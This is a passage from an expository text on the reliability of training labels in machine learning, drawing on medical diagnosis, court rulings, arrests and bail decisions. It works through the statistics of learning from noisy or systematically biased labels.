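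That was an easy test, because the simulated radiologists made exactly the kind of errors the method assumes. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the classifier did better than one trained on majority votes (AUC 0.879 against 0.828). But the estimated labels were barely better than the majority vote (AUC 0.944 against 0.937), and 75 lesions are too few to establish whether the method is better than majority voting.

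### What happens when experts share mistakes

The method assumes that, among cases where the target fact is the same, each expert's errors are independent of the others' and equally likely on every kind of case. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is quite true. Some radiologists are especially good at certain kinds of lesion, and almost all of them recognise an advanced cancer.

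A method that assumes experts err independently can greatly overstate the probability that their shared answer is correct when they don't. For example, three experts might each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 for a disease that half the patients have. If all three vote positive and their errors are independent, the probability of disease is 98.5%. The probability is 80% if they always make the same mistakes, because the second and third votes then add no information.

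Shared mistakes can also distort the method's estimates of who is skilled. It has no outside answers, so it measures each panel member against labels inferred from everyone's votes. If three novices have all learned the same wrong rule, their agreement pulls the inferred labels towards that rule. The novices then appear accurate and the expert who dissents appears inaccurate, so the expert gets even less weight in the next round. The same votes could come from a panel with three good members and one bad one, so telling the two cases apart requires someone to check at least some of the labels by other means.

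More complicated ways of combining votes do not reliably solve the problem. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* (Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker, 2022) cites a comparison of seven methods and another of seventeen, and no method was consistently best in either.

### Votes that do not repeat

Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to find probable labelling mistakes in well-known test sets. Five paid online workers per item then voted on whether the original label was right. Wong and colleagues repeated the vote for nine of the datasets, with five new workers per item, to see whether a second group would produce the same majority labels.

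Krippendorff's alpha measures reliability as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In a set of Amazon product reviews, the old and new majority votes agreed on 64.8% of items, but chance alone would have produced 62.0% agreement, so alpha was only 0.07. It was about the same for film reviews and newsgroup posts, and none of the three values was statistically distinguishable from zero. In those three datasets, the first majority vote gave almost no information about the second. Alpha was higher for the six image datasets, at 0.38 to 0.58, but still below the 0.6 that some researchers treat as a minimum.

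Voting can't help much when individual answers contain little information. If five independent raters are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right only 59% of the time, and if they are all guessing, the majority is no more accurate than chance.

The algorithm had picked out the items most likely to be wrong, which are often the hardest to judge, so the result does not mean that a third of all benchmarks have random labels. The repeat was also imperfect. Workers agreed with one another less than in the original project in all nine datasets, and much less for the image collection ImageNet.

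Wong and colleagues then tried more experienced workers on up to 100 items from each of the nine datasets. Reliability rose in all of them. For the Amazon reviews it rose from 0.07 to 0.64, so much of the earlier disagreement was probably due to the workers rather than the reviews. But for ImageNet, better workers made almost no difference.

### Why experts disagree

Disagreement can have causes other than a mistake, and the remedy depends on the cause. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, by Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), lists other causes, including ambiguous cases, overlapping categories and conditions that change over time.

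Some disagreement comes from plain error. If a grader mistakes dust for a haemorrhage, better training or a second look can correct the label.

In other cases the evidence is insufficient. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) examined a set of photographs, covering 419 skin conditions, that several dermatologists had labelled. Two dermatologists reviewed some of the cases with the most uncertain labels and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a little to labelling mistakes. This was an informal exercise on selected cases, but it is a reason not to treat every minority opinion as an error. Even a careful expert may be unable to tell from a photograph which condition the patient has, and a biopsy might then help more than further opinions about the photograph.

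Vague categories cause a different kind of dispute. The retina specialists in Krause and colleagues' study could agree about every haemorrhage in an image and still be unsure whether there were enough of them to call the disease severe. They resolved many such cases by agreeing on more precise definitions. When grading macular oedema, some had been counting fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, and others only those within one (a disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye). Choosing one limit made their labels consistent but revealed nothing new about the patients.

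Finally, people can understand a case equally well but judge it by different values. Two readers may both know what a comment means and still disagree about whether it is offensive. More evidence may not resolve their disagreement, and a majority label will record the view of whichever group has more members on the panel.

### One label or all of them?

Basile and colleagues argue that datasets should preserve these differences, an approach they call data perspectivism. In its weak form, researchers collect many opinions and then reduce them to one label, while in its strong form they keep all the opinions through training and testing. The simplest way to do this is to copy each case once per vote. If three of five people call a comment offensive, the training set contains three copies labelled "offensive" and two labelled "not offensive", and the model learns to give a probability near 60%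 that the comment is offensive.

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) warns that forcing uncertain cases into single labels favours models that match those labels over models that express realistic uncertainty. If 60% of dermatologists diagnose melanoma, the majority label is "melanoma". On a test that uses only that label, a model that reports 99% confidence in melanoma will score better than one that reports 60%.

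For each skin photograph, Stutz and colleagues used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of condition probabilities consistent with the dermatologists' ranked lists of diagnoses, then scored the AI systems against every set. The usual practice was to combine the lists and keep only the top condition. With a moderate level of trust in the dermatologists, the top diagnosis was seriously uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases, and a system's measured accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on which set it was scored against. When the systems also had to match the second and third most likely conditions, their scores fell sharply and their ranking changed.

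These results depend on how much the researchers choose to trust the dermatologists, and there is no agreed way to set that level of trust. The method also can't reliably separate ambiguous photographs from careless labels. Basile and colleagues list this problem of separating subjectivity from error as an open one for perspectivism. It is the main weakness of strong perspectivism in medicine. If two of five readers have mistaken dust for disease, reporting a 40% probability of disease treats their mistake as a reasonable view. Strong perspectivism also needs more raters, and Basile and colleagues suggest at least 12 for a yes-or-no question.

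The evidence for keeping disputed cases is more straightforward than the evidence for keeping every vote. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on volunteers' labels to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Kenya. One training set included only images on which all the volunteers agreed, a second required 90% agreement and a third only 66%. Each set had 700 images per species. The researchers then tested the models against an expert's labels.

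The models trained with the 66% threshold were the most accurate overall, and their advantage was greatest on images that had divided the volunteers. Such images often show an animal that is far away, badly lit or partly out of the frame, so excluding them leaves few difficult views in the training data. The looser threshold presumably also let in more wrong labels, but the benefit outweighed the harm. The looser threshold did not help models transfer from a Tanzanian dataset to the Kenyan one. Each training image still had a single majority label, so the experiment supports including difficult cases but does not test whether a model should learn from the full set of votes.

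A team can store each expert's answers whatever it decides about training. Aubreville and colleagues published each pathologist's label for every cell alongside the final one. Users of the dataset can take the majority vote, estimate each pathologist's reliability or find the disputed cells, which they couldn't do with the final labels alone.

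## What does a court ruling tell a learner?

When a jury finds a man guilty of robbery, its verdict is evidence that he did it. The verdict also changes his legal status, whereas a pathologist's diagnosis of melanoma doesn't change the mole. The state can now imprison him, and his record will count against him later. He remains a convicted robber even if someone else committed the robbery, unless a court or another authority overturns the conviction.

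The entry "guilty" in a dataset can therefore be read as a record of the man's legal status or of whether he committed the robbery. It is correct about his legal status unless someone copied the verdict wrongly, but it is wrong about the robbery whenever the jury was. A model that predicted every verdict correctly would always be right about legal status, yet it would repeat every mistake the juries made about what happened.

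### When can a procedure be wrong?

The philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by whether a standard outside them determines the right result. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, summarises the distinction. Perfect procedural justice has an outside standard and a procedure that is sure to meet it. For example, if one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, each gets at least half by their own estimate. Imperfect procedural justice has an outside standard but no procedure that always meets it. Rawls's example is the criminal trial, which should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent but sometimes acquits the guilty or convicts the innocent. Pure procedural justice has no outside standard. In a lottery, nobody deserves to win before the draw, and a fair draw makes the result just, whoever wins.

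A fair trial can convict an innocent person, so an accurate record of a conviction can still be wrong about whether the defendant committed the crime. A record of a lottery winner can be wrong only if someone ran the draw unfairly or wrote down the wrong number, because the draw itself determines who wins. Many legal datasets contain both kinds of label. Whether a woman committed a burglary is a matter of fact, but the law may allow a judge to sentence her to either two or three years in prison, and there may be no further fact that makes one of those sentences correct.

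American appeals are generally limited to procedural errors and rarely exonerate anyone, according to *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse*. Exonerations usually come later, for example when compelling new evidence emerges. An appeal court's decision to uphold a conviction is therefore much weaker confirmation than a second pathologist's reading of the same slide, because the judges may never have considered whether the defendant committed the crime.

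### How many death sentences are mistaken?

Courts do not knowingly convict innocent people, so nobody can count wrongful convictions as they happen. In 2006, Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%, a figure that came from dividing known exonerations by all felony convictions. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, call this claim silly. Almost all known exonerations came from a small subset of murder and rape cases. About 95% of felony convictions follow a plea bargain, in proceedings where nobody presents evidence, and few of them are ever reexamined.

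Gross and colleagues studied death sentences, where lawyers and courts search hardest for mistakes. Of 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004, 117 (1.6%) were exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of 2004. That share underestimates the error rate because many of the prisoners had arrived recently, and exonerations took about ten years on average. Another 2,675 had also left death row for ordinary imprisonment, where their cases got much less attention. The exoneration rate among people who no longer faced execution was about an eighth of the rate on death row.

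The researchers therefore estimated how many prisoners courts would exonerate if all of them stayed under threat of execution. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. Suppose 100 people arrive on death row and courts exonerate 2 of them in the first ten years. The state then moves 49 others to life imprisonment, and over the next ten years courts exonerate 1 of the 49 who remain. A simple count gives 3 exonerations in 100. Survival analysis multiplies the chances of not being exonerated in each period, 98/100 × 48/49 = 0.96, which gives an exoneration rate of 4%. This assumes that courts would have exonerated the people who left at the same rate as those who stayed, had they also remained on death row.

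With the real data, the estimate was 4.1% after 21.4 years on death row, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. The assumption behind it is probably wrong in two opposite directions. Officials take the most care just before an execution, so the 943 executed prisoners were probably less likely to be innocent than those who stayed on death row. Courts and governors also tend to reduce the sentence when they doubt a prisoner's guilt, so those moved to life imprisonment were probably more likely to be innocent.

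Gross and colleagues tested how much this matters. If nobody who left death row could have been exonerated, the figure after 21.4 years would be 2.2%. They then assumed that executed prisoners would have had no chance of exoneration and that resentenced prisoners would have had twice that 2.2%, and the estimate came to 4.4%. The assumption about resentenced prisoners is modest, since it puts their chance of exoneration only slightly above the study's main estimate for everybody.

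Exoneration is also an official status, and some exonerated people may be guilty. If 10% of them were, the estimate would fall from 4.1% to 3.7%, and if 20% were, to 3.3%. The method could also make the estimate too low, because it counts everyone who spent more than 21.4 years on death row without exoneration as guilty. There were 216 such prisoners, compared with 107 whose exonerations began under threat of execution. Gross and colleagues conclude that 4.1% is conservative, which is reasonable unless the search for innocent prisoners is almost perfect or wrongful exonerations are common.

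The figure is the share of positive labels that are wrong. It does not give the specificity of a murder trial, which would require knowing how many innocent people stood trial and how many of them juries acquitted. It also doesn't apply to burglary or fraud, which the police and courts handle very differently. It may be too low for other people convicted of capital murder. Interviews with jurors indicate that lingering doubt about guilt is the strongest available predictor of a life sentence, so innocent defendants are probably more common among those sentenced to life than among those sentenced to death. A dataset that records only "guilty" gives both groups the same label.

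### The same claim before different judges

Death sentences are unusual in getting so much later scrutiny. For most rulings, researchers can learn more by comparing judges who hear similar cases, much as they compare pathologists who read the same slides. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, did this for American asylum claims, including 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. Administrators at each court assign nearly all cases without regard to their strength. Two judges in the same building who hear many claims from the same country should therefore get similar mixes of strong and weak ones. The judges' decisions were far from similar:

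| Court and applicants' nationality | Average grant rate | Lowest judge | Highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombian | 30% | 5% | 88% |
| New York, Albanian | 67% | 5% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indian | 52% | 3% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 36% | 9% | 81% |

The two Los Angeles judges decided 117 and 118 Chinese claims. One granted 9% and the other 81%, and with that many cases, luck in the assignment can't explain the gap. If each claim has one correct answer, we can calculate a minimum error rate from these grant rates. Suppose half the claims before each judge were valid. The judge who granted 9% must then have wrongly refused at least 41% of all applicants, and the one who granted 81% must have wrongly accepted at least 31%, for a total of at least 72%. A different share of valid claims would change how the errors were divided between the judges, but the total would still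 be at least 72%. The two judges were therefore wrong in at least 36% of cases on average.

These are the most extreme judges in each court, so the calculation does not apply to asylum rulings in general. It also can't show which of the two was more accurate. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues warn that a judge with an unusual grant rate may be deciding fairly while most others on the court are not. Some claims may not have one correct answer, since two judges may believe the same story and still disagree about how much danger an applicant must face to qualify.

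Comparisons between cities are weaker evidence, because the applicants may differ. Chinese applicants won 7% of their cases in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason for Orlando to attract far more genuine claims, but nobody had assigned applicants to cities at random.

A model trained on these rulings would learn about the judges as well as the applicants. If its input identifies the judge, it can learn who is lenient. If not, and two judges hear equal numbers of similar claims but one grants 5% and the other 88%, it will learn to predict a 46.5% chance of success, which matches neither judge's rate and need not reflect the strength of any claim. Applicants with a lawyer won 45.6% of their cases, and those without one won 16.3%. Lawyers may pick stronger cases, but they also find documents and expert witnesses, so a model could learn to treat a true claim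 as weak because the applicant couldn't afford help.

The variation lasted long after this study. In July 2006, the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research group that analyses government records, had reported wide differences between immigration judges, and a month later the attorney general ordered officials to review its findings. Ten years later, TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* reported that which judge heard a case mattered more than before. The economist Mullainathan writes that individual judges in American criminal courts are also inconsistent, treating cases differently from one day to the next.

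### Why arrest is a weak label for crime

Courts also use models to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody has a full record of crimes, so developers usually train these risk assessment tools on later arrests. The tools then predict who will be arrested, although judges want to know who will offend.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines how well arrests track violent crime, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. On average across the states, police made an arrest in 73% of murders, 63% of aggravated assaults, 35% of robberies and 29% of rapes. A tool trained on arrests may therefore rate someone likely to commit rape as safer than someone equally likely to commit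 aggravated assault.

Arrest rates also varied by city. For simple assault, the least serious of the crimes studied, police made arrests in 54% of cases in Nashville and 26% in Memphis. If a man in each city has a 40% chance of committing one further assault that comes to police attention, the Nashville man's chance of arrest for it is 0.40 × 0.54, or about 22%, and the Memphis man's is 0.40 × 0.26, or about 10%. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the Nashville man as about twice as dangerous.

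This error is systematic and, unexpectedly, police made arrests more often when the offender was White. Across all the violent crimes, they made arrests in 56% of incidents with White offenders and 42% of those with Black offenders. For simple assaults, much of the gap came from differences between places. Within Memphis and within Nashville, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but the two cities combined show a gap of 15 percentage points because 89% of the offenders in Memphis were Black, compared with 57% in Nashville. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that people who distrust the police may cooperate less. For drug and traffic offences, other research has found that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest.

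A single correction for race would not fix the labels. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was White, but the difference was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black. The police records are also incomplete. Some police forces may not report incidents that end without an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high. Police also sometimes arrest the wrong person. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, so the share of crimes that lead to arrest is lower than all these figures.

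The same errors affect the model's inputs. Risk tools usually use a defendant's earlier arrests as a feature, and someone who lives where police make few arrests will have both a shorter record and a lower chance of a new arrest. The tool may look accurate because the gaps in its inputs match the gaps in its labels. A developer could use convictions instead of arrests, which would exclude many people whom police arrested by mistake. But a conviction requires an arrest, a charge, and a plea or trial, so even more real crimes would go unrecorded.

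### The defendants whose conduct nobody sees

Bail decisions create a different gap in the data. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, based partly on the risk that the defendant will not return to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains that researchers can observe whether a defendant returns only if the judge released them. Judges therefore determine which cases get labels, as doctors do when they decide whom to biopsy based on their suspicions.

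The danger is greatest when the judge knows something that the dataset doesn't contain. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 60 whose families have come to court to support them, and 6 of these defendants (10%) fail to return. The judge detains the other 40, half of whom would have failed to return. A model trained on the released defendants will estimate a 10% risk for anyone with this file, but if a court followed it and released all 100, 26 would fail to return. Recording the detained defendants as "did not fail to return" would make the error worse by lowering the estimate to 6%.

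According to Mullainathan, Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. Researchers can check the first part directly by following released defendants whom a model rates as risky. The second part is harder to check because a jailed defendant has no chance to miss a court date.

Differences between judges offer a partial solution. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict one releases 80. Researchers can have a model choose the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. The lenient judge released the other 80, so the researchers know how they behaved. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and the researchers did not have to guess how any detained person would have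 behaved. The comparison can't show what would happen if a court released more people than its most lenient judge does. It also measures only missed court dates, whereas a judge may have detained someone for fear of a violent crime.

Researchers are still developing ways to handle the missing labels. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes statistical methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who tried them in a criminal justice setting. D'Amour explains that the problem is difficult because the data come from the decision system that people hope to improve.

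Even an accurate risk estimate would not settle who should be jailed. *Judging facts, judging norms* observes that courts use predictions of reoffending to make normative judgements about bail, sentencing and probation. The court still has to decide whether a 26% chance of a missed court date justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted.

### Predicting what the court will say

Some models predict the ruling itself. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* presents one that covers nearly two centuries of US Supreme Court decisions. It predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of individual justices' votes. Over the past century, it beat a simple guessing rule by nearly 5%, even though the researchers had tuned that rule on the same cases used to score it. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what the Court or the justice did, even if a later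 Court were to overrule the decision as a mistake.

A model's accuracy at predicting rulings can be misleading when the model is given the court's statement of the facts, because judges write it after they have decided. A judge who has awarded custody to a father may describe his stable home at length and mention his missed school meetings briefly or not at all. A model can learn to recognise the result from the way the judge tells the story. Testing it on new judgments won't expose the problem, since judges wrote those in the same way. The accuracy may fall only when a lawyer uses the model before a hearing, when no judge's summary exists. A fairer test would use documents that both sides filed before the ruling. For language models, it would also use cases decided after their training data ended, because a model that was trained on a published judgment may reproduce the outcome from its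 training data.

A model can also predict rulings well by learning the judge's habits. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) used machine learning on 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts, about where children should live after their parents separate, to test whether individual judges' habits influence the outcome. Much earlier work had assumed that judges are interchangeable. The correct answer was again whatever the court had ruled. A model that has learned a particular judge's habits is useful to a parent's lawyer, who wants to know what that judge will do. But its accuracy would be a poor reason to let it advise the judge, since it could have become accurate by copying a habit that has nothing to do with the child's welfare.

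## What does a model learn when its labels contain errors?

A model trained on court rulings learns to predict rulings, including mistaken ones. A model trained on biopsy results learns how likely a biopsy is to find cancer, which can be very different from how likely the patient is to have it. If the labelling errors are random, a developer who knows the error rates can use a simple formula to calculate the second probability from the first. If the errors are systematic, the labels alone may not contain enough information to recover the facts.

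### The biopsy's probability and the patient's

Suppose 1,000 men in a training set have similar prostate scans, and 900 of them have significant cancer. Their labels come from the standard biopsy, which had a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 96% in the PROMIS trial. The biopsy finds the cancer in 432 of the 900 men and wrongly reports cancer in 4 of the other 100, so 436 men get a positive label.

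The usual loss for a yes-or-no label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded label. If a share *q* of similar cases have positive labels and the model gives them all the probability *p*, the average loss is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. With enough data, a model flexible enough to fit each kind of case separately will therefore give these men a score of 0.436, although their chance of cancer is 90%.

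The general formula follows from the two ways of getting a positive label. Either the case is truly positive and the procedure catches it, or the case is truly negative and the procedure gets it wrong. For a case with features *x*:

P(recorded positive given *x*) = sensitivity × P(truly positive given *x*) + (1 − specificity) × P(truly negative given *x*)

The two probabilities on the right add up to 1, so this simplifies to:

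P(recorded positive given *x*) = (1 − specificity) + J × P(truly positive given *x*)

Here J is Youden's J, which is 0.44 for the biopsy. The formula holds only if errors are random. It gives these scores:

| Chance of cancer | Learned score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.040 |
| 30% | 0.172 |
| 50% | 0.260 |
| 90% | 0.436 |
| 100% | 0.480 |

Even a man who certainly has cancer scores below 0.5, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 flags nobody. The ranking is still correct, because the score always rises with the chance of cancer. Lowering the cut-off to 0.26 restores the right decisions, since the model then flags every man who is more likely than not to have cancer.

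### When some tumours are harder to find

Now suppose the biopsy catches 20% of cancers in a part of the prostate that the needle rarely reaches and 60% of cancers elsewhere. If 30% of all cancers are in the hard-to-reach part, the overall sensitivity is still 48%, so the biopsy's published accuracy would look the same as before.

A man whose scan suggests an 80% chance of a hard-to-reach cancer gets a score of 0.04 + 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.168. Another man, with a 30% chance of cancer elsewhere, gets 0.04 + 0.56 × 0.3 = 0.208. The model ranks the second man higher even though his risk is lower, and a cut-off of 0.26 flags neither man.

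More data of the same kind would not help, because it would only bring the model's scores closer to 0.168 and 0.208. Separate cut-offs of 0.12 for hard-to-reach tumours and 0.32 for the rest would restore the right decisions, but the developer can't set them without knowing how often the biopsy misses each kind of tumour.

### Learning from random errors

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the simplest mathematical model of random labelling errors. Its example is a new customs official who must learn to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, staff search every traveller, and the official looks for a rule based on appearance that matches the results. The searches sometimes miss hidden goods or incriminate an innocent person, and each is wrong with the same probability *e*, independently of the others. This probability must be below one half, because at one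 half the results carry no information.

If searches never failed, the official could reject any rule that conflicted with a single result. When some results are wrong, even the correct rule will conflict with them, so Angluin and Laird choose the rule with the fewest conflicts. A rule that is wrong about a share *d* of travellers conflicts with the results at a rate of *d*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*)*e*, which equals *e* + *d*(1 − 2*e*). This rate is lowest when *d* is zero, so with enough examples the rule with the fewest conflicts will be nearly correct.

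Higher error rates make the correct rule harder to identify. If 10% of searches fail, a rule that is wrong about 20% of travellers conflicts with 26% of the results, compared with 10% for the correct rule. If 45% fail, the figures are 47% and 45%. The number of examples that Angluin and Laird prove sufficient grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rules, so it is 64 times as large when 45% of searches fail as when 10% do. Deliberate errors are much more harmful. Angluin and Laird cite work by Kearns and Li on an adversary who can choose misleading examples. For many kinds of rule, an official who wants to be right about 80% of travellers cannot be sure of doing so once the adversary controls 20% of the examples.

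In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, allowed truly positive and truly negative cases to have different error rates, as they do with biopsies. Their method changes the loss so that its average over the labelling errors equals the loss the model would have had with correct labels. Let *L*₊ be the ordinary loss of a prediction if the label is positive, and *L*₋ its loss if the label is negative. The corrected losses are:

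- for a recorded positive: [specificity × *L*₊ − (1 − sensitivity) × *L*₋] / J
- for a recorded negative: [sensitivity × *L*₋ − (1 − specificity) × *L*₊] / J

For the biopsy, the corrected loss is (0.96*L*₊ − 0.52*L*₋)/0.44 for a positive label and (0.48*L*₋ − 0.04*L*₊)/0.44 for a negative one. A man with cancer has a 48% chance of a positive label and a 52% chance of a negative one. Averaging the corrected losses with those weights cancels the *L*₋ terms and leaves *L*₊, the loss for a correct label. The same calculation for a healthy man leaves *L*₋.

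This correction makes training less stable because dividing by J magnifies chance variation in the labels, so a developer needs more data when J is small. Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler method that keeps the ordinary loss but weights the two labels differently. For the biopsy, mistakes on recorded positives get a weight of 0.74 and mistakes on recorded negatives get 0.26, because a negative label is much more likely to be wrong. This gives the same decisions as moving the cut-off to 0.26. On one artificial dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate even when 40% of the training labels were wrong.

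A developer who only wants a good ranking may not need to know the labels' error rates. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this for the AUC, a measure of ranking quality, in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. When errors are random, a model's AUC on the recorded labels increases linearly with its AUC on the true labels, so the same model is best by both measures. The same holds for balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, but not generally for accuracy.

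A developer can sometimes read the error rates off the model's scores. In the table above, the lowest possible score is 0.04, which is 1 minus the specificity, and the highest is 0.48, which is the sensitivity. This works only if the data include some cases that are certainly positive and some that are certainly negative, called anchor points. If no man's chance of cancer were above 90%, the top score would be 0.436 and the developer would underestimate the sensitivity.

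Menon and colleagues tested the approach on a set of emails by flipping 20% of the positive training labels and 40% of the negative ones. The model's error rate, measured against correct labels, rose from 6.5% to 10.8% when it used estimated flip rates, and to 10.3% when it used the true ones. Most of the increase therefore came from the wrong labels rather than from misjudging how many there were.

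### Errors that vary from case to case

Random error is a convenient assumption that researchers still rely on. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) assumes that error rates depend only on the true class, and cites evidence that methods based on this assumption can work even when it is false. But Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, point out that people are more likely to mislabel a blurred image than a sharp one. When error rates vary like this, a developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each kind of case, rather than once for all cases.

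Some systematic errors do little harm. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, considered errors that are more likely for some kinds of case than others, but equally likely whether a case of a given kind is truly positive or truly negative. As long as fewer than half the labels for each kind of case are wrong, a case that is more likely positive than negative still gets a score above 0.5.

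The ranking can still change. Suppose labellers get 40% of blurred images wrong and 5% of sharp ones. A blurred image with a 90% chance of being positive scores 0.58, while a sharp one with a 70% chance scores 0.68. Both scores are on the correct side of 0.5 but in the wrong order. A doctor acting on any risk above 10% would need a cut-off of 0.42 for blurred images and 0.14 for sharp ones, so using 0.5 for both would miss many patients.

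Menon and colleagues also proved that the ranking is preserved if errors are most common on truly ambiguous cases, with a further condition on how the two error rates differ. This plausibly describes people who label handwritten digits and occasionally confuse a 6 with a 7. It doesn't fit the hard-to-reach tumours, because the biopsy misses most of them even when the scan leaves little doubt that they are there.

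The harm from systematic errors in general depends on how often the most likely label differs from the most likely fact. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that if this happens in a share *ε* of cases, any method of learning from two-valued labels can have an error rate at least *ε*/2 above the best possible. With enough data, ordinary training that ignores the errors exceeds the best possible rate by at most about *ε*, so they conclude that ignoring the errors is nearly optimal.

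That conclusion applies to the worst case, where the developer knows nothing about how the errors arise. In the simple biopsy example, ignoring the errors means flagging nobody, but a developer who knows the sensitivity and specificity can make the best decision for every patient.

Ignoring label errors can work well if a model first learns to represent images without labels. Zhu and colleagues took such a model and trained a simple classifier on its representations, using CIFAR-10N, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object labeled by ordinary people. In the collection's worst set of labels, 40% are wrong. The classifier was 95.7% accurate, although its training made no allowance for errors.

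With ten possible labels, errors can be spread over several classes, so the correct label can remain the most common one for each kind of photograph. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a wrong label is more common than the correct one for at most about 4% of the photographs. The biopsy has only two possible labels and misses 52% of significant cancers, so men with significant cancer get the wrong label more often than the correct one.

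### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose a model has learned from unlimited data that 16.8% of men with a certain kind of scan get a positive biopsy. If the biopsy's specificity is 96%, this could be because 80% of these men have cancer and the biopsy catches 20% of those cancers, or because 23% have cancer and it catches 60%.

These two worlds would produce the same labels in the same proportions, so a learning algorithm would have no basis for treating the men differently in one than in the other. If it flags them, it makes the wrong decision in the world where 23% have cancer, and if it doesn't, it makes the wrong decision in the world where 80% do. A larger network or a better loss function would not help, because the labels don't contain the information needed to tell the two worlds apart.

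Im and Grigas turned this argument into a theorem using three kinds of case. One kind is always positive, another is always negative, and the third differs between two possible worlds. With one choice of error rates, two-thirds of the third kind are positive in the first world, and the procedure records a quarter of the positives as negative. In the second world, only a third of them are positive, and the procedure records a quarter of the negatives as positive. In both worlds, half of the third kind are recorded as positive.

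The theorem applies to any learning method, however many labels it has. If the miss rate and false alarm rate for a case can add up to as much as *ρ*, there is some world in which the method's expected error rate is at least *ρ*/16 above the best possible. With the error rates in this example, *ρ* is 0.5 and this minimum gap is about 3 percentage points. The certain cases would reveal the error rates if errors were random, but they don't help here because the procedure may make different errors on the third kind of case.

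### What can tell the two worlds apart?

The most direct solution is to check some of the cases with a better procedure. Urologists could give 100 of the men in the ambiguous group the much denser template biopsy from PROMIS. About 76 would test positive if 80% of the group had cancer, and about 22 if 23% did. The template biopsy misses roughly 5% of significant cancers, but it is accurate enough to distinguish these two possibilities. A reliable estimate of the standard biopsy's sensitivity in that part of the prostate would also be enough.

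Repeated labels can also help. *InstanT* (2023) states that three independent, informative labels per case are enough to identify error rates that vary by case, but two are not. For yes-or-no labels, this is because each kind of case has three unknowns: the chance that it is truly positive, the sensitivity and the specificity. Two labels per case provide only two independent numbers, since the shares of cases with zero, one and two positive labels must add up to 1. A third label per case adds a third independent number.

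The labels must be independent given the target fact, but three standard biopsies taken by the same route would probably all miss the same hard-to-reach tumour.

Another source is the labeller's own confidence, which *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) proposes recording with each label. Breast pathologists agreed with the expert panel more often on cases they considered easy. But confidence can help identify only the errors that the labeller has some way of noticing. A pathologist cannot see from the slide, for example, that the needle missed the tumour.

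Developers can also make assumptions in place of new evidence. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists several from earlier methods, such as a limit on the error rate, or the idea that errors come from particular parts of an image. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) assumes that similar cases have similar error rates. Such assumptions rule out some possible explanations of the labels, but developers cannot always tell from the labels when an assumption is false. A developer who assumed that the biopsy had a sensitivity of 48% everywhere would put the ambiguous group's chance of cancer at 29%, and could not detect the mistake from the labels if the true chance were 80%.

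### Memorising wrong labels

The calculations so far assume that a model has enough data to learn how often each kind of case gets each label. A large neural network can also memorise the labels of individual training cases. *ChronoSelect* (2025) recounts early experiments showing that networks could memorise a whole dataset of random labels. Arpit and colleagues later found that networks tend to learn simple patterns from the correct labels first, and fit the wrong labels only later in training.

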